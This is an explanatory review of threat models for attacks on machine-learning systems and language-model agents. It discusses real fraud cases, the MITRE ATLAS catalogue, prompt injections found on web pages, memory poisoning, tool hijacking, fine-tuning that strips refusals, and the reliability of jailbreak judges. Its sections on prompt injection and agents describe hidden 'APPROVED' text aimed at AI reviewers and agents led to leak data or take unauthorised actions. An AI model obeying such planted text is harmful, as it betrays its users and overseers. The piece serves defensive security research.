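To find out what attackers had done, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports, but a search for "evasion" found only two and one for "adversarial machine learning" found six. So they examined the logs of a cybersecurity company, the design of Facebook's spam defence and the records of a hacking contest.

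### Phishing pages that puzzled a detector

The company's product detects phishing pages, which imitate well-known sites to collect people's passwords. Several image classifiers examine a picture of each page, each with its own job, such as identifying the logo or finding login forms. The detector combines their results into a score, then blocks the page, allows it, or sends it to human analysts if the score is inconclusive.

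Apruzzese and colleagues looked at pages imitating the 40 sites that phishers copied most in July 2022. A phishing detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and could not confidently classify 9,174. Two of the researchers inspected these by eye until they had found 100 that somebody might have altered to fool the model. Those 100 were roughly 2% of the 4,600 or so pages they checked, so deliberate evasion looked rare among the uncertain pages. The detector had trouble with the rest because they were unlike its training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

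The tricks in the 100 pages were simple. Phishers restyled the company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23) or cropped the image (20). Others stretched the logo, laid duplicate login forms over one another, or wrote "Passwrd" for "Password". Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. The counts for the 11 tricks add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Most of the common tricks stop software from reading the text in an image. Phishers have used them for that purpose for decades, and tricks like blurring a logo don't require gradients.

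Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that phishers choose low-effort methods that work, but they don't rule out that some used gradients. An image altered by an algorithm can look just like one altered by guesswork, and the researchers say that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. The sample is also limited to partial successes, the pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it reveals little about attackers who did better. An attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, and no analyst would have seen it.

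These phishers are easy to classify in the Berkeley taxonomy. Their attacks are exploratory and violate integrity. They are also indiscriminate, because a phisher with many pages needs only some of them to get through. But the taxonomy doesn't cover the quality of the feedback an attacker gets. To learn whether the detector had flagged a page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on the company's blocklist.

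### Four layers of spam defence

Research papers on evading spam filters usually assume that one classifier reads a post and immediately blocks or allows it. At Facebook, a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get past four layers:

- Automation: is a script or bot doing this? This layer stops anyone who sends many test posts in a short time.
- Access: did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
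- Activity: does the account behave like a spammer's, for example in how fast it acts or whom it contacts?
- Application: does the content itself break the rules?

The deep-learning classifiers that researchers attack are mostly in the last layer. If the earlier layers work well, most of what reaches it comes from real users breaking a rule on a small scale. After the layers reach a verdict, a separate component decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a test for bots, or wait. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post can get different responses at different times. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may be allowed to post less often.

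Blocks unrelated to the picture matter for label-only attacks that average many yes-or-no answers to find a direction in which to change an image. Suppose Facebook blocked 30% of the test posts at random. Each would count as a "no", but because the test patterns are random, their effects would roughly cancel out. The average would keep its direction and lose 30% of its strength, so the attacker would need about twice as many posts for the same precision (1/0.7² ≈ 2). Binary search is more fragile, since a single misleading "no" sends it to the wrong half of the line. An attacker would also need a supply of accounts, because Facebook can ban the ones that send the tests.

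In NIST's terms, this spammer has testing data control and perhaps query access. Both labels are accurate, but they don't cover the number of accounts, the delay, or the possibility that the answer doesn't come from the model. One of Apruzzese's co-authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, so the information is first-hand, but it describes the system's design, not how often spammers beat it.

### The contest winner who finished last

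In a 2021 contest, security companies gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven machine-learning detectors. Contestants had to rewrite each page's code so that the page looked the same in a browser but every detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They could see those probabilities and send as many queries as they liked. If entries tied, the one with the fewest queries won.

Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Research papers usually compare attacks by number of queries, and the first team used the fewest. But that team, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, submitted its perfect entry on the last of the 42 days, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12.

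By the calendar, the winners took up to 84 person-days, compared with 12. That exaggerates the difference in work, since the winners waited to see how others did. They had planned to copy the detectors by sending many queries, but when they saw that the leader had needed only a few hundred, they relied instead on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth team's 9,982 queries were automated and probably took little human effort, so that attack might have been the cheapest of the four for a criminal who pays nothing per query.

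The number of queries, which the earlier taxonomies left out, describes this contest well, but it doesn't measure expertise or time. Debenedetti and colleagues' cost formula, which adds a penalty for flagged queries, has no term for them either. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. In his view, the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable signature, not calculating the altered input.

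### A catalogue built from cases

Academic taxonomies start from what an attacker might want, know and access. MITRE (2023), an American non-profit research organisation, says its ATLAS catalogue is based instead on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system with permission in order to test it.

ATLAS describes attacks in terms of tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, such as gathering information about the target or getting access to its model. A technique is a way of doing it, such as downloading a public model that resembles the victim's. Each case study lists the techniques somebody used, in order. The data MITRE (2026) published in July contain 16 tactics, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking. The other two, getting access to the model and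 preparing the attack on it, together cover most of what the academic taxonomies describe. One of the 16 is persistence, which means keeping a foothold after a restart or a change of passwords. None of them covers the attacker's costs or the number of attempts.

Since September 2025, each technique in MITRE ATLAS has had a maturity label. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique worked in research, "demonstrated" that it worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker used it in a real incident. Collecting public models and datasets to prepare an attack is "realized", while reading the victim's journal articles is only "feasible". One incident is enough for a technique to be labelled "realized", so the label doesn't show that the technique is common.

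ATLAS began in June 2021 with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021) and had 33 by September 2025. EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, more recently counted 57. It calls them "real-world case studies", but some are exercises. CTID (2024), a MITRE research centre that works with companies, says its new cases came from both real attacks and red-team exercises. The count also grew partly because more effort went into collecting cases. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 companies added more than 20 case studies, made it easier to submit new ones, and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

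The table classifies six of the cases. The entries under "Knowledge" are inferences from the recorded steps.

| Case | Who did it | Goal | Knowledge | Access | What the axes leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Criminals | Make harmful pages look harmless | Almost none | Their own pages, with a slow verdict | Cheap variations in bulk |
| Face check of a Chinese tax system | Two fraudsters | Pass as a particular person | How the check got its video | The video | A shell company, and a fraud that began in 2018 |
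| Identity checks by ID.me | One fraudster | Pass as many people in turn | Almost none | ID photos and selfies | Wigs, forged licences and at least 180 claims |
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay | Twitter users | Make it post abuse | That it learned from users | The messages it learned from | Many people acting together |
| Microsoft Azure service | A red team | Cause wrong answers | The model and its data | Queries to the live system | Four steps before the team attacked the model |
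| Mobile identity checks | Researchers | Pass as a particular person | How the check got its video | The video | The risk of arrest, which researchers don't run |

The first four cases in the table are malicious and the last two are demonstrations. Only the Azure red team resembles the white-box attacker of research papers. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, the team had the target model and its data, prepared altered inputs offline, checked them through an exposed interface, and then used them on the production system. Six cases are too few to show that criminals never do this. A red team may also use such methods because its job is to test the model, while a criminal can stop at the first thing that works.

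ATLAS's entry for the phishing study overstates what the study found. According to the summary in PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, the logs contained adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, but Apruzzese and colleagues had said that they couldn't establish this. The record also adds that other parts of the company's system identified the phishing sites even though the visual model had failed.

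### Faces that matched

Two of the frauds in the table beat face recognition, but neither record describes the kind of attack studied in face recognition papers.

In the tax case, two people in China set up a shell company and needed access to the local government's tax system. They used an app that replaces a phone's camera feed with a chosen video, and showed the face check a generated video of the person they were impersonating. They then sent invoices to supposed clients and, according to PromptRiskDB, fraudulently collected $77 million. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, files this under "adversarial example". But if the video showed the right face, the recogniser identified it correctly. The system failed because it relied on the video coming from a live camera.

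The ID.me fraud needed even less technology. ID.me checks identities for government benefits, among other things. One man collected stolen names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, and obtained fake driving licences with photos of himself in different wigs. He then uploaded each licence with a selfie, and the system matched the two because both showed him. PromptRiskDB records that he filed at least 180 fraudulent claims, and that the authorities approved dozens of them and paid him at least $3.4 million. He could fail many times because each stolen identity gave him another attempt.

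Specificity describes the goals in both cases well, since each fraudster had to pass as a particular person. A perturbation budget doesn't apply to either, because the attackers didn't need to stay close to an original image. They were limited by the supply of stolen identities, the work of forging documents and the chance of being caught. Robust accuracy on a face dataset would have predicted nothing about either fraud.

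Researchers have also repeated the camera trick, streaming a deepfake video to a mobile identity check and logging in as the victim. ATLAS lists this demonstration separately, and PromptRiskDB lists only potential financial harm from it. MITRE's red team used a method closer to the academic literature, altering a person's physical appearance or surroundings to make a commercial face identification service return a chosen wrong answer. For even this attack, PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* lists ten steps, some of them ordinary hacking, such as finding a valid account.

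Some attackers don't touch the model. In *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk at a US government conference, Liaghati (2025) gave recent examples of malicious attacks on the systems that host AI. Integrity, availability and privacy still describe the damage here, but the knowledge and query axes hardly apply to an intruder who comes in through the server.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

Public evidence is now better for prompt injection than for any other attack on language models, because anyone who plants instructions on a web page leaves them where others can find them. Three groups have searched for such instructions.

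Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. It searched for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each match, and had people check the results. The model's and the human checks are essential because a simple search mostly turns up articles about prompt injection. Most of the remaining cases were pranks, notes to guide AI summaries, attempts to get a business recommended, or attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

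A small number of pages tried to steal data or to make an assistant delete its user's files. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, such as ones using methods researchers published in 2025. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the count, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media.

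*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Most of the injections used a few recurring templates. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code, so they were meant for machines to read. In 5,200 controlled experiments on 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. That rate was for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and models that received the page with its structure intact followed the instructions less often.

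The third search found a more familiar kind of crime, a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described it in a March 2026 report, *Fooling AI Agents*. The page contained hidden text addressed to an AI system that reviews advertisements. The text said that a compliance team had already checked the page, and it repeated the word "APPROVED". Unit 42 calls this the first reported case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer.

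Unit 42 also found pages that attempted unauthorised payments, data destruction and the theft of sensitive information, and it argues that criminals are now using an attack that had been mostly theoretical. Google describes a milder threat, but the two accounts are compatible because both found malicious attempts and neither showed that any of them worked. Unit 42 ranks attacks by what the attacker intended because defenders can seldom see which ones succeed. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks, which is a reason to read the word "weaponized" with some caution.

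The goal axis fits the scam advertisement as well as it fits spam, since the attacker wants something harmful to pass as harmless. But the attacker may not know which company's reviewer will read the page, or whether any AI system will. The hidden text takes almost no effort to add, doesn't change what customers see, and stays in place for every system that visits later, so an attack that works 8% of the time or less could still be profitable.

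### Copied models and poisoned data

Public records are a much poorer guide to model copying. An attacker can copy a language model by collecting its answers, but only the provider sees the queries, and they can look like any customer's. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference* lists a 2019 replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 by Brown University researchers, which ATLAS classes as an exercise. The term "query access" covers both a student with one account and a company that can pay for thousands of accounts. For copying, that difference matters more than anything the attacker knows.

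Poisoning has a longer public record, though Carlini and colleagues in 2023 found no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison web-scale datasets. MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, an early version of the ATLAS collection, includes the chatbot Tay and a poisoning case involving VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share suspicious files. Both fit the causative side of the Berkeley taxonomy, because the attackers supplied material that others would learn from. The taxonomy doesn't describe the crowd behind the Tay attack. Many people sent the chatbot messages without having to break into anything, and their motive seems to have been amusement.

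ATLAS also lists as a real incident a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a software library that many developers use to build models. NIST would class it as a supply-chain attack, which describes it better than any combination of goal, knowledge and query access. Two years earlier, none of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed had named the supply chain as their main worry.

### When the attacker's labour gets cheaper

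AI tools can also change attacks without giving the attacker any new knowledge or access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale application of generative models". The report draws on investigations of break-ins, the group's own research and Google's observations of how its Gemini models are used. It is one company's judgement, and Google sees less of what attackers do with other companies' models. Google's study of web pages also predicts that prompt injection will become more common and more sophisticated, partly because attackers have begun using AI agents to automate their work.

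If that is right, the largest effect may be on the labour and expertise that the contest showed attackers need. Rewriting a phishing page in dozens of ways used to take weeks of work and a detailed knowledge of web pages, and a language model that writes code can do part of that work. Gradient attacks could also become more attractive, since building the tool around the calculation would take less labour.

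The oldest scheme, by Dalvi and colleagues, handles this best because it assigns a cost to every change an attacker makes. In their toy spam filter, disguising the advertisement cost 3, too much for a spammer who earned 2 from a delivered message. If software cut the cost of a change to a tenth, the disguise would cost 0.3 and that spammer would start using it, even though the filter and the spammer's knowledge of it and access to it had stayed the same.

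## Do the same axes fit language models and agents?

Most of the attackers described so far are outsiders trying to evade a classifier. Someone who attacks a language model may instead be the customer typing the prompt, or a stranger whose web page the model reads while working for that customer. The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has a separate scheme for generative AI that covers both.

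### A fourth objective and a new capability

The scheme keeps the grades of knowledge from white-box to black-box, and the objectives of availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. It adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's technical restrictions on how the system is used. Jailbreaks are the main example. Vassilev and colleagues don't specify which uses count as misuse, because people get around restrictions in much the same ways even though developers forbid different things.

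A jailbreak also fits their definition of an integrity violation, in which the attacker forces a system to work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. The separate category is still useful because the harm falls on different people. A manipulated summary harms the person who trusts it, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets the answer they asked for, and the people at risk may never have used the system.

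Three of the scheme's four capabilities (training data control, query access and model control) also appear in the scheme for predictive AI, though an attacker may now get model control through a public fine-tuning service or a downloaded copy. The fourth, resource control, is new and lets the attacker change documents, web pages or other material that the model reads while it works.

Resource control partly replaces testing data control from the other scheme, but it can do more damage because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker can use a sentence on a web page to make an assistant do a different task, whereas a spammer can only raise or lower a filter's score. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command.

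### Who is attacking whom

An attack is "direct prompting" if the attacker is the system's main user. If a third party plants the instructions, it is "indirect prompt injection", and the main user is often the victim. A threat model therefore has to specify whose interests the attack violates as well as what the attacker wants:

| Attacker | Route | Example | Who is harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
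| A chatbot's user | Prompts | Gets a forbidden answer | People outside the system |
| A chatbot's user | Prompts | Extracts the hidden instructions that an application's builder wrote | The builder |
| A stranger | An email that an assistant reads | Makes the assistant forward private mail | The assistant's user |
| A stranger | A web page that a chatbot reads | Makes the chatbot recommend a fraudulent product | The chatbot's user |
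| Anyone | Downloaded weights | Trains the model to stop refusing | People outside the system |

The term "prompt injection" describes how an attack is delivered but doesn't specify its goal. NIST's index lists it under all four attacker objectives. An attacker with only resource control can tell an assistant to finish a very long task before it answers (availability), leave a source out of a summary (integrity), or leak the user's data (privacy).

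The legitimate parties can also disagree. A shop might instruct its chatbot to recommend only the shop's products. By NIST's definition, a customer who persuades the chatbot to recommend a rival's product has carried out a prompt injection, although the customer may just want honest advice.

When an agent remembers past conversations, an attacker can be a user when the attack begins and a third party when it takes effect. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which one user's ordinary queries lead an agent to store malicious records, which the agent later retrieves while working for someone else. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average.

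The software that turns a model into an agent can also change the priority the model gives a piece of text. Developers train models to rank the application builder's instructions above the user's, and the user's above whatever a tool returns. Some agent software rewrites the user's request and places it among the builder's instructions. In an experiment that Shahriar and colleagues review, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused every malicious request when tested on its own. The share it clearly refused fell to 93.3% when the request moved into the builder's instructions, 73.3% when the model also worked in several steps, and 53.3% when the software also gave it a running record of events.

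### Control of the weights

In image classification, a white-box attacker can read the parameters but not change them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that changing them would make the attack trivial, because the attacker could retrain the classifier to be inaccurate.

Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a language model can use any copy of it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download the model, train it until it stops refusing, and ask the question. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention. The altered model doesn't have to stay good at anything else.

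Some researchers are trying to build models that resist such retraining. Rando and colleagues argue that these defences are harder to evaluate, because the evaluator has to search over the model's parameters, and there are often a thousand times as many parameters as values in an input. The evaluator also has more settings to choose for each attack. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of security than it would be for an image classifier.

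The label "white-box" covers both attackers who can read the weights and attackers who can rewrite them. This is another reason to list read and write access separately, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend.

### What papers on agents assume

Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers on the security of agents, 86 of which were about threats. Of those 86, 77 stated the attacker's access to the model:

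| Access to the model | Share of 77 papers |
| --- | --- |
| Queries only | 51.9% |
| None | 27.3% |
| White-box | 15.6% |
| Grey-box, such as knowing the builder's instructions | 5.2% |

Almost four in five papers assumed an attacker with no inside knowledge of the model, while the best-known work on image classifiers assumed the opposite. Carlini and Wagner's attacks used the network's parameters, and Rando and colleagues describe an attacker with the weights as the strongest in the older research. The difference is one of emphasis, since image researchers also studied weaker attackers, as the 164 attacks in Suya and colleagues' survey show.

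Shahriar and colleagues say the pattern partly reflects convenience, since query attacks need no weights or training. They also take it as evidence that people can compromise agents without inside knowledge. It does show this is possible, but a review of published attacks is a poor guide to how often such attempts fail, because researchers seldom publish attacks that don't work.

An attacker with no access to the model can still be powerful. In the ToolHijacker attack, the attacker publishes a tool with a malicious description and waits for agents to select it, which worked up to 96.7% of the time on one benchmark. For agents, where an attacker can insert text may matter more than what the attacker knows about the model. Shahriar and colleagues could identify the route attackers used to insert text in 74 papers. Attacks came through the user's query or the builder's instructions in 42 of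 them (56.8%), tool responses in 24, what the agent observes on screens or in files in 20, retrieved documents in 17, and messages between agents in five. No paper covered an attack on the agent's reflections on its own work.

They describe the literature's typical attacker as an outsider who works through channels the agent already reads. Outsiders usually can't write in the user's conversation, although more than half of the papers attack it. Attacking the conversation is appropriate for the 23 of these papers that study jailbreaks. Another 13 study injection attacks, and anyone citing them should check whether the attacker is the agent's user or a stranger.

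The table shows the attackers' objectives in the 79 papers that stated them. Most papers stated several, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. The last column gives the closest match in NIST's scheme, though some matches are only approximate.

| Objective | Share of 79 papers | Closest NIST objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised action | 65.8% | Integrity |
| Data theft | 46.8% | Privacy |
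| Forbidden content | 38.0% | Misuse |
| Financial harm | 35.4% | None |
| Deception or misinformation | 27.8% | Integrity |
| Denial of service | 17.7% | Availability |
| Gaining privileges or taking over the system | 12.7% | None |
| Theft of intellectual property | 5.1% | Privacy |

Financial harm has no match because it can follow from any of NIST's four objectives. The image benchmarks' goal of causing any wrong answer doesn't appear here either, although an attacker who only wants to disrupt an agent comes close. An attacker who wants an agent to transfer money has to make it take that particular action, and stopping it from doing its normal job isn't enough.

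### Why success is harder to define

A program can score attacks on an image benchmark or check whether an assistant sent an email it should not have sent. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear. However, "harmful" content has no formal definition.

They also explain why the perturbation budget doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. The right label for a photo depends on what it shows, so replacing a cat with a dog isn't an interesting attack, and researchers limit how much the attacker may change. A forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the prompt, so researchers let the attacker use any prompt. But asking the model to repeat a harmful passage would then count as a successful attack, although it reveals no new weakness. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

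Searching for the worst case is harder too, because gradients are less useful for text and the attacker's goal can't be written as a formula. Many attacks therefore maximise the probability that the reply begins with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help", which only loosely matches the real goal. Rando and colleagues say that such searches are often little better than random and that people still found the strongest attacks. People also found the strongest attacks in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran.

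There are objections to this pessimism, some of which Rando and colleagues discuss. One is that real attackers can type anything, so researchers are no longer studying a toy problem. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images correctly, because the developer only has to rule out certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it's hard even to define what the model must never produce.

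They recommend that papers state whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and that the second kind use narrow, well-defined problems. This seems sensible, but it would bring back the danger Gilmer and colleagues described, that a convenient test problem gradually becomes the whole field's focus.

### How reliable are the judges?

Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the reply didn't begin with a standard refusal. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge the reply. Rando and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about these judges. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Attackers can fool the judge. And a defence that filters replies much as the judge does will score well even if it makes the same mistakes.

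In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that earlier evaluation methods greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgement. Jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so a reply could comply with the request and still be useless.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger check. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, had one judge pick out the replies it considered harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. They tested four other judges on a sample that was half harmful according to the human labels. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance.

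This doesn't mean that judges are useless in general, because the sample contained only replies that one judge had already counted as successful attacks, which excluded the obvious refusals. But attackers who keep trying produce many such borderline replies. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 replies to a request and selects the one a judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless replies is 63%. An attack can therefore look stronger just because it submits more replies to the judge.

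The researchers correct reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. This corrects for false successes but not for successes the judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it passed as safe.

Some judges are more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successful in one set and 3.9% in the other. The developers of JADES built the first set, which may have helped it there, but it also did best on the second.

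JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse. The second set contained 330 replies, of which people judged 73 successful. The published percentages imply that this judge flagged 85, including 30 failures, and missed 18 successes. Its overall success rate of 26% would have been fairly close to the human figure of 22%, but more than a third of the replies it flagged were failures. Its accuracy was 85.5%, and a judge that called every reply a failure would have scored 78%.

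Judges can also undercount successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested a classifier trained for the task and three general language models on 596 human-labelled replies. The classifier found 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. The general models found between 6% and 65%. For every 100 harmful replies, the classifier would therefore report about 117 successful attacks, and the weakest model would report six or seven. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful passage reversed the general models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, so a model that begins with a polite refusal and then answers the question could look much safer than it is.

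Some disagreements come from different definitions. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work. The StrongREJECT judge's score depends on how specific and convincing a reply is. A confident but vague recipe could therefore be a success under the first definition and nearly a failure under the second.

For agents, the attack success rate also depends on which stage of the attack researchers count as success. In WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, up to 85.7% of attacks diverted the agent from its task, but only 16.7% achieved the attacker's final goal. Shahriar and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the rate for the final goal and state exactly what they counted.

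### Additions that recur

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, propose a longer list of axes for attackers of world models, which predict what will happen if a robot, car or program takes a given action. Their list has six dimensions:

- the attacker's objective;
- the phase of the system's life in which the attack happens, from data collection to later updates;
- the access surface, meaning the parts the attacker can reach, such as sensor readings, memory or logs;
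- knowledge, graded from white-box to black-box;
- capability and budget, including read or write permission and the number of queries;
- persistence and adaptivity, meaning whether the attack survives a memory refresh or retraining, and whether the attacker adjusts it along the way.

The first, second and fourth resemble the older taxonomies. The access surface appears under other names: NIST's resource control, the routes that Shahriar and colleagues counted, and Apruzzese and colleagues' proposal to describe access component by component. It mattered less in the older schemes because a spam filter gives an attacker few ways in.

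The query budget fills a gap in both NIST's scheme for generative AI and the older taxonomies. Papers on agents also rarely report the resources an attack takes, and only 14 of the 86 threat papers gave them in tokens or time.

Persistence is also a tactic in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and it is essential for describing an attack like MINJA. Shahriar and colleagues point out that a benchmark can't detect memory poisoning if it clears the agent's memory between tasks. Only one of the 25 benchmark papers they reviewed covered persistent memory.

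Wang and colleagues also want researchers to report the furthest point an attack has been shown to reach: a change in the model's internals, predictions, plan or action, actual harm, or harm that survives an update. Under this rule, altering the pixels that a robot's model predicts counts as a successful attack on the robot only if its behaviour also changes. The gap between the two WASP figures shows why the same rule would help with software agents.

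The six dimensions don't cover the attacker's money and labour, or whose interests the attack violates. The second omission may matter less for a factory robot with one owner than for an assistant that takes instructions from a developer, an application builder and a user, and reads messages from strangers.

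## Should defenders plan for the worst case or for likely attackers?

The criminals in the incident records blurred logos, wore wigs and replaced camera feeds, while researchers prefer to test defences against an attacker who knows everything about the system. An operator with a limited budget has to decide which of these attackers to prepare for.

### The case for the worst case

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with a fully informed attacker, because a defence that survives this attacker also survives one who knows less, but not vice versa. As long as both attackers have the same goal and can make the same changes, one strict test replaces many weaker ones, and defenders don't have to guess which attacker they will face. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but similarly say the main reason to analyse them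 is to test systems against worst-case adversaries and to evaluate mitigations.

Attackers also improve. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a test with a fixed attacker is relevant only to the extent that the attacker would find a damaging input if one existed. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their study of ten detectors, but they now discourage other researchers from citing that study to justify such tests.

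The third argument applies even if nobody wants to attack, because a deliberate search can find rare failures that random testing would miss. If a powerful attacker can't make a system misbehave, Carlini and colleagues consider this strong evidence that it won't misbehave by chance. However, the evidence covers only the kinds of change the attacker could make, so a driving system that resists tiny pixel changes could still fail in fog.

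Worst-case tests usually allow only small changes to the input. Carlini and colleagues defend this limit partly by arguing that a model that fails such a test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, which draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users, concludes that most relevant attackers can't make changes that small and are free to make larger ones. Which view applies depends on the system. Failing the test is a real warning for a system that accepts uploaded image files, because an attacker can adjust every pixel. It means less for a system that takes its images from a camera, because somebody standing in front of the camera usually can't do that.

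### The case for likely attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues assume that no system is foolproof, so they see the purpose of security as making attacks take more time and money or making failure more painful. Security engineers have called this the principle of work factor since the 1970s. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* gives a practical reason to apply it to machine learning. Even when the researchers knew a system's software and its model's parameters, they seldom broke it on the first attempt. A system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs could therefore defeat an attacker who would eventually have succeeded. The usual measure of robust accuracy does not reflect this benefit, because the attacker in the test can try as often as the computing budget allows.

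Attackers can also reach their goals without adversarial machine learning. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, discusses the fear that somebody will alter a medical scan so that a model misdiagnoses cancer. Anyone who could reach the scan undetected could more easily edit the patient's record. Malware authors can likewise get past a scanner with cheap "packing" tools that disguise a program's contents.

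In the 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Berlin also asked why Sophos should prioritise adversarial examples when its detectors already missed many attacks that were more common. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if somebody used them on a large scale. Biggio replied that the research makes attacks harder and shows that models don't learn what people expect. Apruzzese and colleagues think both were right, because Berlin meant large-scale attacks and researchers often study subtle ones.

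If attackers are limited, defences that stop only limited attackers have value. Other researchers might say that two papers violate Kerckhoffs's principle by testing defences against such attackers, but Apruzzese and colleagues defend the papers. They also caution that attackers with limited knowledge can sometimes do almost as much damage as fully informed ones.

### What robustness costs

Raff and colleagues distinguish security, which includes the whole process of maintaining, checking and deploying a model, from robustness, which is the model's own resistance to adversarial attacks and has a separate cost. They estimate that an ordinary model costs $40 to $100,000 to train, and that a robust one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Cheaper methods exist, but Apruzzese and colleagues question whether methods that are cheap in research are also cheap to deploy.

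Robust models are usually less accurate as well. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. The error rates are then

ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + A·p

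robust model: 1 − A + z

If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when the accuracy it gives up is less than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the fraction of inputs that are attacks. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and every attack fools it. It gets 5.95% of inputs wrong, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate to do better. In the Gmail study, the strongest version of training on attacked files lowered accuracy from 99% to below 90%. By this rule, that would be worthwhile only if more than about one file in eleven were an attack.

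The assumption that robust models stop attacks this well is optimistic. If the robust model in the 95% example stopped only 60% of attacks, it could lose at most 0.6 points of accuracy before it became the worse choice. Raff and colleagues also say that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite, because A·p rises with A.

The assumption of equal costs works in the other direction. When a lender's model wrongly approves an honest borrower, the lender may get the money back, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an error on an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model is better when

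z < r·A·p / (1 − p + r·p)

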